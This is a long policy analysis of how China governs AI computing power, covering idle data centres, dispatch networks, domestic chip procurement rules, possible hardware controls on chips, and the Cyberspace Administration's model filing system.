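Local governments built too much computing capacity. They expected state-owned companies and government agencies to buy it, but too few did, and many data centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. Hanso, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that struggling property investors saw data centres as a place to put their money and that some local officials wanted government subsidies. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that some local governments had rushed to build without a clear plan for using the centres.

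The Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association found in 2025 that companies were using only 34% to 41% of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Many western centres mostly stored data, and analysts joked that the programme had become "East Data West Storage". Low rack use means that a city has put up buildings before finding equipment or customers for them, not necessarily that its chips are idle. Such a city can add AI chips quickly when demand arrives, which may be part of the reason Qingyang could more than double its capacity in 2025.

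Some local targets were very high. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, aimed for 800 EFLOPS by 2027, about half of China's total at the end of 2025. All of Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Hanso doubts that the target is feasible but found that Ningxia government documents support it.

Beijing corrected its approach in 2025. The NDRC reviewed the whole sector, examined new projects more closely and banned small computing facilities funded by local authorities. It also began to look for purchase contracts and minimum levels of use before approving a project. More than 100 projects had fallen through in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The NDRC wasn't responsible for all of these, since many local governments were already worried about their investments. Zhongwei also changed its incentives and now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

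Local governments built where the programme designated, but for about two years Beijing did not effectively limit how much they built. The NDRC could stop projects when it chose to.

### Idle chips and a shortage at the same time

A year later, the big technology companies could not get enough chips. Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president explained that the company had long wanted to buy GPUs but couldn't, the China Securities Journal (2026) reported in June. Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud business, said no chipmaker had enough production capacity to meet demand. By March 2026, AI models in China were processing 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as in early 2024.

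Yet the same newspaper quoted Xia Lixue, head of the computing company Infinigence, as saying that China's AI computing centres ran at less than 60% of capacity on average. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, said that most customers other than developers of foundation models used less than 20% of the GPU capacity they rented. Both men sell services meant to make use of idle chips, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But CAICT's finding that some centres carry far heavier loads than others also suggests that some capacity sits idle.

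Some chips sit idle while companies are short of them because the idle chips often don't meet those companies' needs. Training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about ten thousand chips, so a city with 500 idle older chips of a less common make can't help Tencent train one. Smaller centres could run finished models for users, provided their chips can run the software. Beijing could therefore direct the use of every idle chip in the country and still do little to relieve the shortage of training capacity.

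### Monitoring and dispatch

The National Data Administration has got much further with monitoring computing centres than with scheduling work on them. CCPIT reported that at the end of 2025 the administration's platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity. That was 6.9% of the national total of 1.59 million PFLOPS.

Dispatch moves data and computing tasks between sites over a network. A China Mobile product manager told People's Daily that the dispatcher chooses a site based on how urgent a job is, what type of chip it needs and how much the customer can pay. The chosen site then does the calculation. Remote surgery would need priority, while model training and film rendering can wait.

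Other counts of shared capacity are similarly small. According to Sun, MIIT's interconnection system had linked 149 providers with 163 EFLOPS by April 2026, about 9% of the national total at the time. China Mobile's computing network, including dozens of outside partners, had 61 EFLOPS in August 2025. That equals about 8% of the country's AI capacity, though the 61 EFLOPS also included ordinary and supercomputing capacity. These pools may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. Definitions also differ between sources. Chongqing alone reported 30 EFLOPS of schedulable capacity for 2025, which would be more than a quarter of the National Data Administration's figure for the whole country. The city plans to reach 100 EFLOPS in 2027.

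Several obstacles keep the share low.

Computing jobs can't move freely between centres because their chips and software are often incompatible. Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software and Huawei's use CANN, so a program written for one won't run on the other without changes. China's centres use more than ten types of chip, with different compilers and communication protocols, Xia said. Moving a model between them can require rewriting a lot of code, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a study of AI computing services. A dispatcher can still send a job written for Huawei chips to a centre that has them, but the country then has many separate pools of computing power instead of one.

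Network delay is less of a problem than it used to be. Beijing's goal was to send data between sites within 20 milliseconds, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that many western centres missed it. The China Securities Journal reported that by June 2026 the delay was below 20 milliseconds between all eight hubs and from every province to the hubs. Distance still matters when a job needs a lot of data. Tang pointed out that moving data from the south to chips in the north wastes considerable resources.

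Moving data is also expensive. According to Hanso, renting a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which could make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. Some routes are also indirect, with data from Qingyang going west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an before heading east. Prices have since fallen on at least one route. Fang said that a line of 100 gigabits per second between Jinan and Beijing now cost 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, whereas two years earlier it might have cost more than a million. Hanso's and Fang's prices must be for very different services, but cheaper lines would make western centres more attractive.

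The most persistent obstacle is that owners prefer to control their own chips. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computer engineering, said in 2025 that the commercial problems of connecting centres might be harder than the technical ones, because each centre has its own operator and business model. The China Mobile manager said a year later that nobody had settled whether there should be a single dispatcher or how to share the profits. Centres that joined the National Supercomputing Internet, the state-backed marketplace, used their capacity 40% more on average in 2024, which gives centres with idle capacity a good reason to join. But Tencent is short of chips and would gain little by offering them to outside users, and it already has its own system for dividing them among training, running models and processing video.

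Beijing has so far chosen not to force companies to share their chips. MIIT's interconnection plan describes its approach as led by the market and promoted by the government, and the NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. A company that declines to share is therefore acting within the policy. The 7% measures what owners have agreed to make available, and in an emergency Beijing could probably obtain more by ordering the companies it owns to share.

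Better networks could eventually make dispatch matter more for training. Fang argues that fast lines between scattered centres could support large training runs, which would help China make up for weaker individual chips. In Shanghai in June, Huawei exhibited an optical system that it says preserves at least 98% of computing efficiency over long distances. If such systems work for large models, a dispatcher could assemble a training cluster from several cities, and so could a company trying to avoid attention.

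### Computing vouchers

Vouchers let a government influence who gets computing time without owning any chips. The government pays part of a customer's bill, so it can favour certain companies and uses. Chongqing's plan expands its vouchers, links them with loans for buying computing time, and encourages its districts to issue their own.

The sums spent on vouchers are too small to affect leading developers. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS). At that price, Hohhot's annual voucher budget of 50 million yuan would buy at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Tencent's capital investment in the first quarter of 2026 was about 640 times that budget. Vouchers can help a start-up or a university adapt an existing model, and they can put some of a city's idle racks to use.

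### What the state owns

Six companies dominate China's cloud market, according to CAICT. Three belong to the state-owned carriers, and the other three are Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The carriers also own the long-distance lines between data centres and run dispatch platforms that bring in other companies' spare chips. They are present in seven of the eight hubs on Hanso's list. The central government controls the carriers and can tell them what to build and whom to serve, so they are the state's most direct way of influencing who gets computing power. Local governments own other data centres through their investment companies.

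The state-owned share of the capacity that could train leading models is much harder to estimate, because the National Data Administration's figures do not show who owns the country's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips. If each cluster had exactly 10,000 chips, with speeds between those of Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100, their combined peak speed would be 130 to 420 EFLOPS, or 8% to 26% of the national total. The clusters' true share is higher if some are much larger. Even the low estimate of 130 EFLOPS is more than the 110 EFLOPS that the national platform could schedule, some of which is probably in smaller centres.

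The state certainly owns more computing capacity than it dispatches. The state-owned carriers are among the few companies that can afford clusters of this size, and they may well own a large minority of the 42. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek train many of China's best-known models, and the first three can afford to build their own clusters. Hanso credits East Data West Computing with supporting DeepSeek's training, but the evidence is a notice from the city of Wuhu about making a DeepSeek model available on the local cluster, which doesn't show that DeepSeek trained it there. The state probably owns a much smaller share of the chips that train leading models than of all AI chips.

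The state can cut off developers that rent chips more easily than those that own them. Fang expects foundation model developers to combine capacity from several suppliers. If one of those suppliers is China Telecom, Beijing can have it end the lease, and the developer loses those chips at once. To stop a company that trains on its own chips in its own building, officials would have to order the company itself to stop or cut off its electricity.

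## Does requiring Chinese chips give the state control over computing?

When a company trains models on its own chips and buys them from Huawei rather than Nvidia, Beijing has authority over the supplier as well as the buyer, and could have Huawei refuse to sell to a customer. There is no public evidence that it has done so. The rules that push data centres towards Chinese chips govern whose chips a buyer may install, but don't restrict what it trains on them. In 2026, Beijing seems to have checked buyers of Nvidia's chips more closely than buyers of Huawei's.

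### From office computers to AI chips

The pressure to buy Chinese AI chips comes from an older campaign called Xinchuang, short for "information technology application innovation", which aims to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive Chinese IT systems. Its earlier targets included Intel and AMD processors, Oracle databases and Microsoft Windows. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that MIIT had added AI chips to the campaign's list of approved products for the first time, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. The list is meant for ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. The government did not publish the list, but some agencies and state-owned companies had already received it, along with their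 first formal written instructions on the subject.

China's published purchasing rules are milder than a requirement to use Chinese chips. A September 2025 notice from the State Council's General Office gives Chinese products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing from January 2026. A Chinese server offered at 12 million yuan counts as 9.6 million when officials compare bids, so it beats a foreign one at 10 million on price. The notice forbids buyers from specifying a brand or excluding one because of its ownership or place of registration. A product counts as Chinese if it is made in China. Assembly there can be enough until the finance ministry sets minimum shares for Chinese components, which it has five years to do. For now, a server assembled in China with Nvidia chips could apparently qualify.

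### The order on state-funded data centres

In November 2025, Reuters reported a much stricter order, in a story that Free Malaysia Today ran as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. Two people told Reuters that new data centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

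Outsiders know of this order only through those two unnamed people. They did not say which regulators had issued it, and it was unclear whether it applied to the whole country or only to some provinces. The CAC and the NDRC did not answer Reuters's questions. If the order is national, it applies widely, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021.

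Enforcement seems to have been uneven. Some projects stopped before construction began, including one in a north-western province where a private company with state funding had planned to install Nvidia chips. But a year later Reuters found projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia chips (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026). It had examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments, the kind of buyer the order was meant to reach.

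The 23 billion yuan covers planned as well as finished sites, and buildings and power systems as well as chips. Some of the projects may have been far enough along in 2025 to get an exemption. Even so, local governments were openly planning projects that used Nvidia chips a year after the order, so either the order didn't apply to them or they expected no punishment for violating it.

### What changed in 2026

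The public sector's preference for Chinese chips became more formal on 26 May 2026, when two official evaluation centres, one for information security and one for state secrets, published a list of nine AI chips that had passed tests of security and reliability. The chips came from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei, Alibaba and Hygon, and the certificates last three years, as Li Na reported in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026). All nine passed at Level I, and the centres had announced no AI chips at any higher level, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*.

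In practice, government agencies and centrally owned companies use the list as a catalogue. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that Cambricon is missing, although MIIT had approved its chips in December. An unnamed source said companies choose whether to submit their chips, so Cambricon may not have applied.

The NDRC was also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, mostly run by China Mobile and China Telecom. Citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Constantin (2026) wrote in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. That would leave up to 20% for foreign suppliers, so the draft is slightly looser than the order of November 2025.

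Private companies got more freedom to buy foreign chips, but only with permission. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to tell the government how many it wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

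The first Nvidia H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. In September MIIT asked large technology companies for their plans to buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a chip for professional computers. *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that ByteDance alone wanted about a million because Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could not meet its needs.

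### How many AI chips China makes

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei delivered about 812,000, nearly half of the Chinese companies' total.

Estimates for 2026 are much higher. American officials concluded in late 2025 that Huawei could make several million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. Their estimate may be unreliable, since six months earlier they had expected Huawei to make 200,000 in 2025. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

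Analysts disagree about how much of the market Chinese chips have. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall to 21% in 2026, as Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to make up 23%. But another research firm, IDC, estimated that Nvidia alone still supplied 34% of AI chips in the first half of the year, AsiaOne reported.

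| Estimate | Period | Chinese share | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 2025 | 41% | 59% |
| TrendForce, in Deng | 2025 | 66% | 34% |
| IDC, in AsiaOne | First half of 2026 | At most 66% | At least 34% |
| TrendForce forecast, in Deng | 2026 | 79% | 21% |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by more than rounding can explain, so the firms are probably counting different products. The 2026 figures suggest that Chinese designs make up between three-fifths and four-fifths of new AI chips. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, also says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but Huawei acknowledges that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

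These figures cover only new chips. The Chinese share of chips already in use must be lower, because Nvidia supplied most of the market for years, but it could quickly approach the share of new chips because so much of the country's capacity is new. The Chinese share of total computing speed is probably lower still, because many Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's. Officials should have better figures from the 2025 national survey. As of July 2026, Nvidia's chips still led in training the most advanced models, according to Levi Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

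### Designers and factories as control points

An AI chip passes through several companies before it trains a model. Huawei or Cambricon designs it, a factory makes it, a manufacturer builds it into a server, and a data centre installs it. Beijing has authority over all of these steps when the chip is designed and made in China. It could require designers to record every buyer, decide how factories divide their output, or forbid a sale.

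Chip design is not very concentrated. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run a new model from the AI company SenseTime on the day of its release in November 2026. Internet companies also design chips for their own use. When Alibaba uses chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head, there may be no sale for officials to block.

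Factories are a better place to apply control, because all seven chip designers on the May security list compete for production at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC's factories ran at more than 93% of capacity in 2025, so a designer that lost its place there would have few alternatives.

Beijing has already intervened at SMIC. *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) cites people familiar with the matter who said in November 2025 that the government was influencing how SMIC divided its output and trying to put Huawei first. The government wanted to get more AI chips out of scarce factory capacity. Saif Khan, a former American official who worked on export controls, said China would fall short of demand even if it made five times as many chips as estimated, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces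 Widening AI Chip Crunch*.

This rationing determines which designers get their chips made, and affects AI developers only indirectly. If Huawei gets more of SMIC's output, Cambricon gets less, and developers with software written for Cambricon's chips may have to wait. As far as outsiders know, Huawei can still sell its share to whomever it likes. Officials could use the same method against a particular developer that designs its own chips. For instance, they could reduce Alibaba's supply by having SMIC make fewer chips for T-Head, though there is no report that they have done this.

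SMIC's central position may not last, partly because Beijing wants more factories. According to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, central and local governments have pressed the main chipmakers to expand, and Hua Hong, the second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined the effort to make advanced chips with some technical help from Huawei. Other factories linked to Huawei are preparing to follow. Some designers also avoid the most advanced production lines. MetaX, a Shanghai start-up, links several smaller chips made with older technology, which use more power but are easier to get made. If production spreads in these ways, officials who wanted to control AI through chip factories would have to monitor more of them.

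Even if officials never refused a sale, a record of buyers would let them compare the number of chips Huawei reported selling to a company with the number the company declared in MIIT's register. A large difference would suggest that the company had a hidden cluster or had resold chips. The monitoring systems described earlier record chips only after installation, and no public evidence shows that Beijing collects chipmakers' sales records for comparison.

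By contrast, Beijing reviews each buyer of Nvidia's chips, asking how many the company wants and for what purpose before granting or refusing an import licence. This is close to what advocates of compute governance recommend, although Beijing does it to protect its chip industry and address security worries. Such checks are easy because legally imported chips have to pass through customs. To check buyers of domestic chips in the same way, Beijing would need a new checkpoint at the factory or the designer, since those chips never cross a border.

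### Large clusters on Chinese chips

Chinese companies make up for slower chips partly by connecting more of them. In July 2025 Huawei presented the CloudMatrix 384, which uses an optical network to link each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips to every other. Systems like this use a lot of electricity, but they let a developer treat hundreds of chips as one machine.

The largest state-run cluster of Chinese AI chips with a published chip count is in Zhengzhou, Henan province, at the core node of the national supercomputing network. It began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 chips and had 60,000 by mid-April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). The cluster is for scientific research. Users describe what they need in ordinary language, and an AI agent divides the work into tasks, chooses models and assigns computing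 resources.

Xinhua gave the number of chips but not their speed. If each had a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the cluster would equal 20,000 H100s, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. This assumes all 60,000 chips could work efficiently on one model, which is difficult even with Nvidia's chips and software.

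The state can decide who uses the Zhengzhou cluster because a state-backed network operates it. The state would have the same control if the cluster contained Nvidia chips.

Private developers are planning clusters on Chinese chips too. DeepSeek reportedly intends to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The cluster would have well over twice as many chips as Zhengzhou's. Building it would further the procurement campaign's goal, but the procurement rules would still give officials no say over the models DeepSeek trained there.

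### Controls built into the chips

Beijing could gain more direct control if the chips themselves reported or limited their use. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this.

A chip could help prove its location by replying to signals from servers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. That would be enough to show that a cluster had moved to another province, but not which building it was in.

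Chips could also record how much calculation they do. Ansari explains that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access, power use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an operator can reach them through the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, so might be able to alter the readings to hide a training run. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks every instruction and all the data going in and out. The control would fail if that processor broke down or an attacker broke into it.

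A licence that expires goes further, because it can stop the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, each licence lets the chip do a set amount of calculation. When that runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. The designers would scatter some 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, so that an attacker couldn't disable the control by breaking one. These would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But no working prototype exists, and Ansari rates this kind of metering as still needing research.

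Slowing a chip down may be easier than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to slow a simulated Nvidia A100 by restricting its access to memory. Making the chip's main cache (a store of data close to its processors) slower to respond cut a language model's writing speed by 80%. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size barely affected writing, but made the model up to 80% slower at reading a prompt. The extra circuits were tiny. The paper proposes them as a way to restrain an AI model that misbehaves, and its tests covered using a model, not training one. A government could use similar circuits if it held the key that activated them.

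There is no public evidence that chips from Huawei or any other Chinese maker include location checks, tamper-proof usage records or expiring licences for the government's use. Reports on the May security list mention no such requirement. The operator's software can read how heavily Chinese chips are being used, and Xiamen's reporting interface relies on this, but the operator controls that software.

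Even without new chips, Beijing could learn a lot about how data centres use their computing power. According to Ansari, classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators who try to disguise their work. Data centres already collect most of the data the classifiers need, so adding power and network data to reports like Xiamen's would be quicker than redesigning Huawei's chips.

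### Beijing's complaints about Nvidia

Beijing has publicly objected to such controls when another country might use them. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Free Malaysia Today reported that Chinese officials also discouraged large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips that year because of security concerns.

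Beijing probably did not want Washington to be able to track or disable chips in China, and it would not have that worry about controls whose keys it held. But the controls would still be a weakness, because foreign spies who stole the keys could shut down chips in Chinese ministries and banks, whose buyers had chosen them from a list of "secure and reliable" products. Huawei's foreign customers would also have the same reason to distrust its chips that Beijing gave for distrusting Nvidia's. Beijing could limit these risks by requiring the controls only in chips for commercial AI clusters in China, but chipmakers would then have to make two versions.

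If Beijing decided to require the new controls, it would not be too late. More than three-quarters of the AI computing capacity China is aiming for in 2030 did not yet exist in June 2026. Even if the controls took as long to develop as Ansari expects, some of that capacity could include them, though chips installed before they were ready would not.

### Would developers be easier to control?

Chinese officials often describe their goal for technology as *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "independent and controllable". An NDRC spokesperson used the phrase in May 2026 when explaining that the commission was guiding work to make Chinese AI models run better on Chinese chips. In chip policy, it mainly means that no foreign government can cut off the supply or interfere with the equipment. A chip can meet that standard even if the Chinese state does not know what its owner is training.

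A better argument that requiring Chinese chips gives the state control is that developers would come to depend on suppliers Beijing can command. A company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips can't quickly switch to another make, and it needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's best chips. If Huawei refused to supply it, the company would struggle to build its next cluster. DeepSeek had to delay a model in 2025 because of a chip shortage, according to people familiar with its operations cited by Wei and colleagues, so a deliberate refusal would probably hurt a developer too.

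This pressure would be strongest while chips are scarce. If SMIC, Hua Hong and the newer factories make enough for everyone, a developer refused by Huawei could buy from one of Huawei's many competitors, unless officials ordered them all to refuse. More suppliers would also mean more resellers from whom a developer could buy quietly.

Beijing also has reasons not to use this power. It wants Huawei and its competitors to sell more chips so that they can afford to improve them, and it wants DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep up with American developers. MIIT, an obvious choice to keep a register of chip buyers, also has the job of promoting the chip industry. Officials would probably refuse a sale only if they thought a developer's work was a serious threat, and by then the developer might already have the chips it needed.

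## What do China's rules on registering algorithms and models cover?

Chinese officials learn about AI models mainly through the filing system of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which covers services for the public. Before launching a chatbot in China, a company has to file it and let officials test it, but it has no such duty if it trains a more capable model and keeps it for its own staff. Officials could not learn what a company's models can do from a list of chip buyers, even a complete one. None of the CAC's rules depends on how much computing power went into a model.

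### From news feeds to AI companions

The CAC began by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see next in a news or video app. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022, and public anger shaped some of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces a provision on scheduling workers to a 2020 magazine article about how delivery apps' algorithms set routes and delivery times that endangered couriers.

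The 2022 rules created the algorithm registry. A company must register any algorithm that has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. It submits its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and its own assessment of the algorithm. Bit Wise points out in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the deadline is ten working days after launch. The registry therefore started as a record of services already running.

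Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect on 10 January 2023. They also require companies to register, including those that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu has therefore registered its Ernie model twice, once for its own app and website and once for products it sells to businesses.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the draft required a security assessment of every generative AI service for the public and required everything a model produced to be "true and accurate". If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have had three months to retrain it. Seven Chinese scholars proposed assessing only services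 that could sway public opinion. The final *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) adopted that limit. The CAC issued the measures jointly with six other bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

The newest rules cover services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions, virtual partners and counselling apps. The CAC released a draft on 27 December 2025, and the final version kept its main thresholds. Five agencies issued that version in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a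 machine, and they may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. The law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that ordinary customer service bots and work assistants are exempt.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks above all of these rules. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical standards and monitoring risks more closely. The article mentions computing power only as infrastructure for the state to promote, and it gives developers no new duties. However, the amendments raise the maximum fine for serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

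### What triggers the duties

| Rules | In force since | What triggers registration or a security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Power to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | The same |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | The same, for services to the public in mainland China |
| Human-like services | 15 July 2026 | A launch, a new human-like feature or a major technical change; 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; a possible risk to national security or the public interest |

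Bit Wise found that officials apply the phrase about public opinion more broadly than its wording suggests, to all typical chatbots and image generators open to the public. Some people in the industry said officials had even included products meant only for businesses.

Only the rules on human-like AI services set user thresholds. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* gives the same two thresholds for the December draft as Latham & Watkins gives for the final text. Both are low relative to China's generative AI users, who numbered more than 700 million in June according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Every launch already requires an assessment, so the thresholds mainly make a provider repeat it once the service becomes popular.

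Training compute does not appear in the table. The number of users indicates how many people a service could influence, which is what the CAC has mostly cared about, but not how capable its model is. A laboratory can therefore train a model for its own engineers with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, without filing, while a start-up that uses 5 × 10^20 FLOP to adapt an open model and offers it as a public chatbot has to file.

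### How a chatbot gets through filing

A company with a new chatbot starts with the algorithm registry. Chinese lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise between April and June 2024 described this step as largely a formality. If the chatbot is for the public, the company then goes through a second, much harder procedure that lawyers call large model registration. The 2023 measures do not describe it as a separate step. One of the lawyers said the practice came first and formal rules might come later.

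For this second filing, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its service agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that the provincial cyberspace office can use to query the model before release. Some lawyers said the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing.

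The tests are mostly about content. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published guidance that told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks fall into five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 questions. A national standard followed in 2025, with more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. In its translation of that standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's research centre CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

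If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always try again, so a refusal is in effect a delay with no fixed end. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies are stuck or have given up.

The delays were longest in 2023. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the guide to China's AI bureaucracy, said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023. Baidu presented Ernie in March that year and opened it to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the new measures took effect. Sheehan says that approvals were essentially licences then and have since become more like registration, though companies' staff still spend many hours on the tests.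 China Briefing reports that agents who handle the paperwork charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan per filing, which is little even for a start-up.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licensing system. The legal scholar Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms only need to register their assessments, while Sheehan points out that the CAC withheld acceptance until it was satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the CAC's powers better, because a company needs the CAC's acceptance before it can launch, and the CAC could become as strict as it was in 2023 without changing the rules.

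### How many models have filed

The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024 and 346 by April 2025. The total had passed 700 by the end of 2025, China Briefing reports, and the CAC accepted another 48 services in March 2026. Filings of all kinds, including those for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, exceed 6,000.

In April 2025 the algorithm registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. That was nearly eleven times the number of services that had completed the second, harder filing. One reason may be that many products can run on the same model.

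The CAC accepted about 20 models a month between August 2024 and April 2025, and more than 40 a month over the rest of 2025. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering whether to limit the full procedure to high-risk models. The CAC may have hired more testers since then, but Sheehan's account suggests it has also made the process easier.

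### How the CAC punishes companies

The best-documented recent enforcement cases concern labels. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on text, images, audio and video made with AI. In April 2026 the CAC had local authorities sanction three ByteDance products for failing to label such content: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI. Mills reports that the sanctions were warnings and orders to fix the problem.

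A July 2026 case went beyond content. Sheehan said that after a CAC campaign against problems in AI applications, the developer MiniMax had to add safeguards to stop its product from generating malicious code.

Fines are unlikely to deter the largest companies. Tencent's capital investment in 2025 was nearly 8,000 times the new maximum fine of 10 million yuan. The CAC has more leverage because it can delay a product or create other problems for a company. It also keeps in close touch with developers. At least until a year or two ago, it held weekly meetings with their policy staff, according to Sheehan. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, said on the same podcast that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without registering it or warning officials first.

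### What companies don't have to file

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Many models never reach the public. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, and only about 45% of them were registered. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models, and Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions never intended to put their models online.

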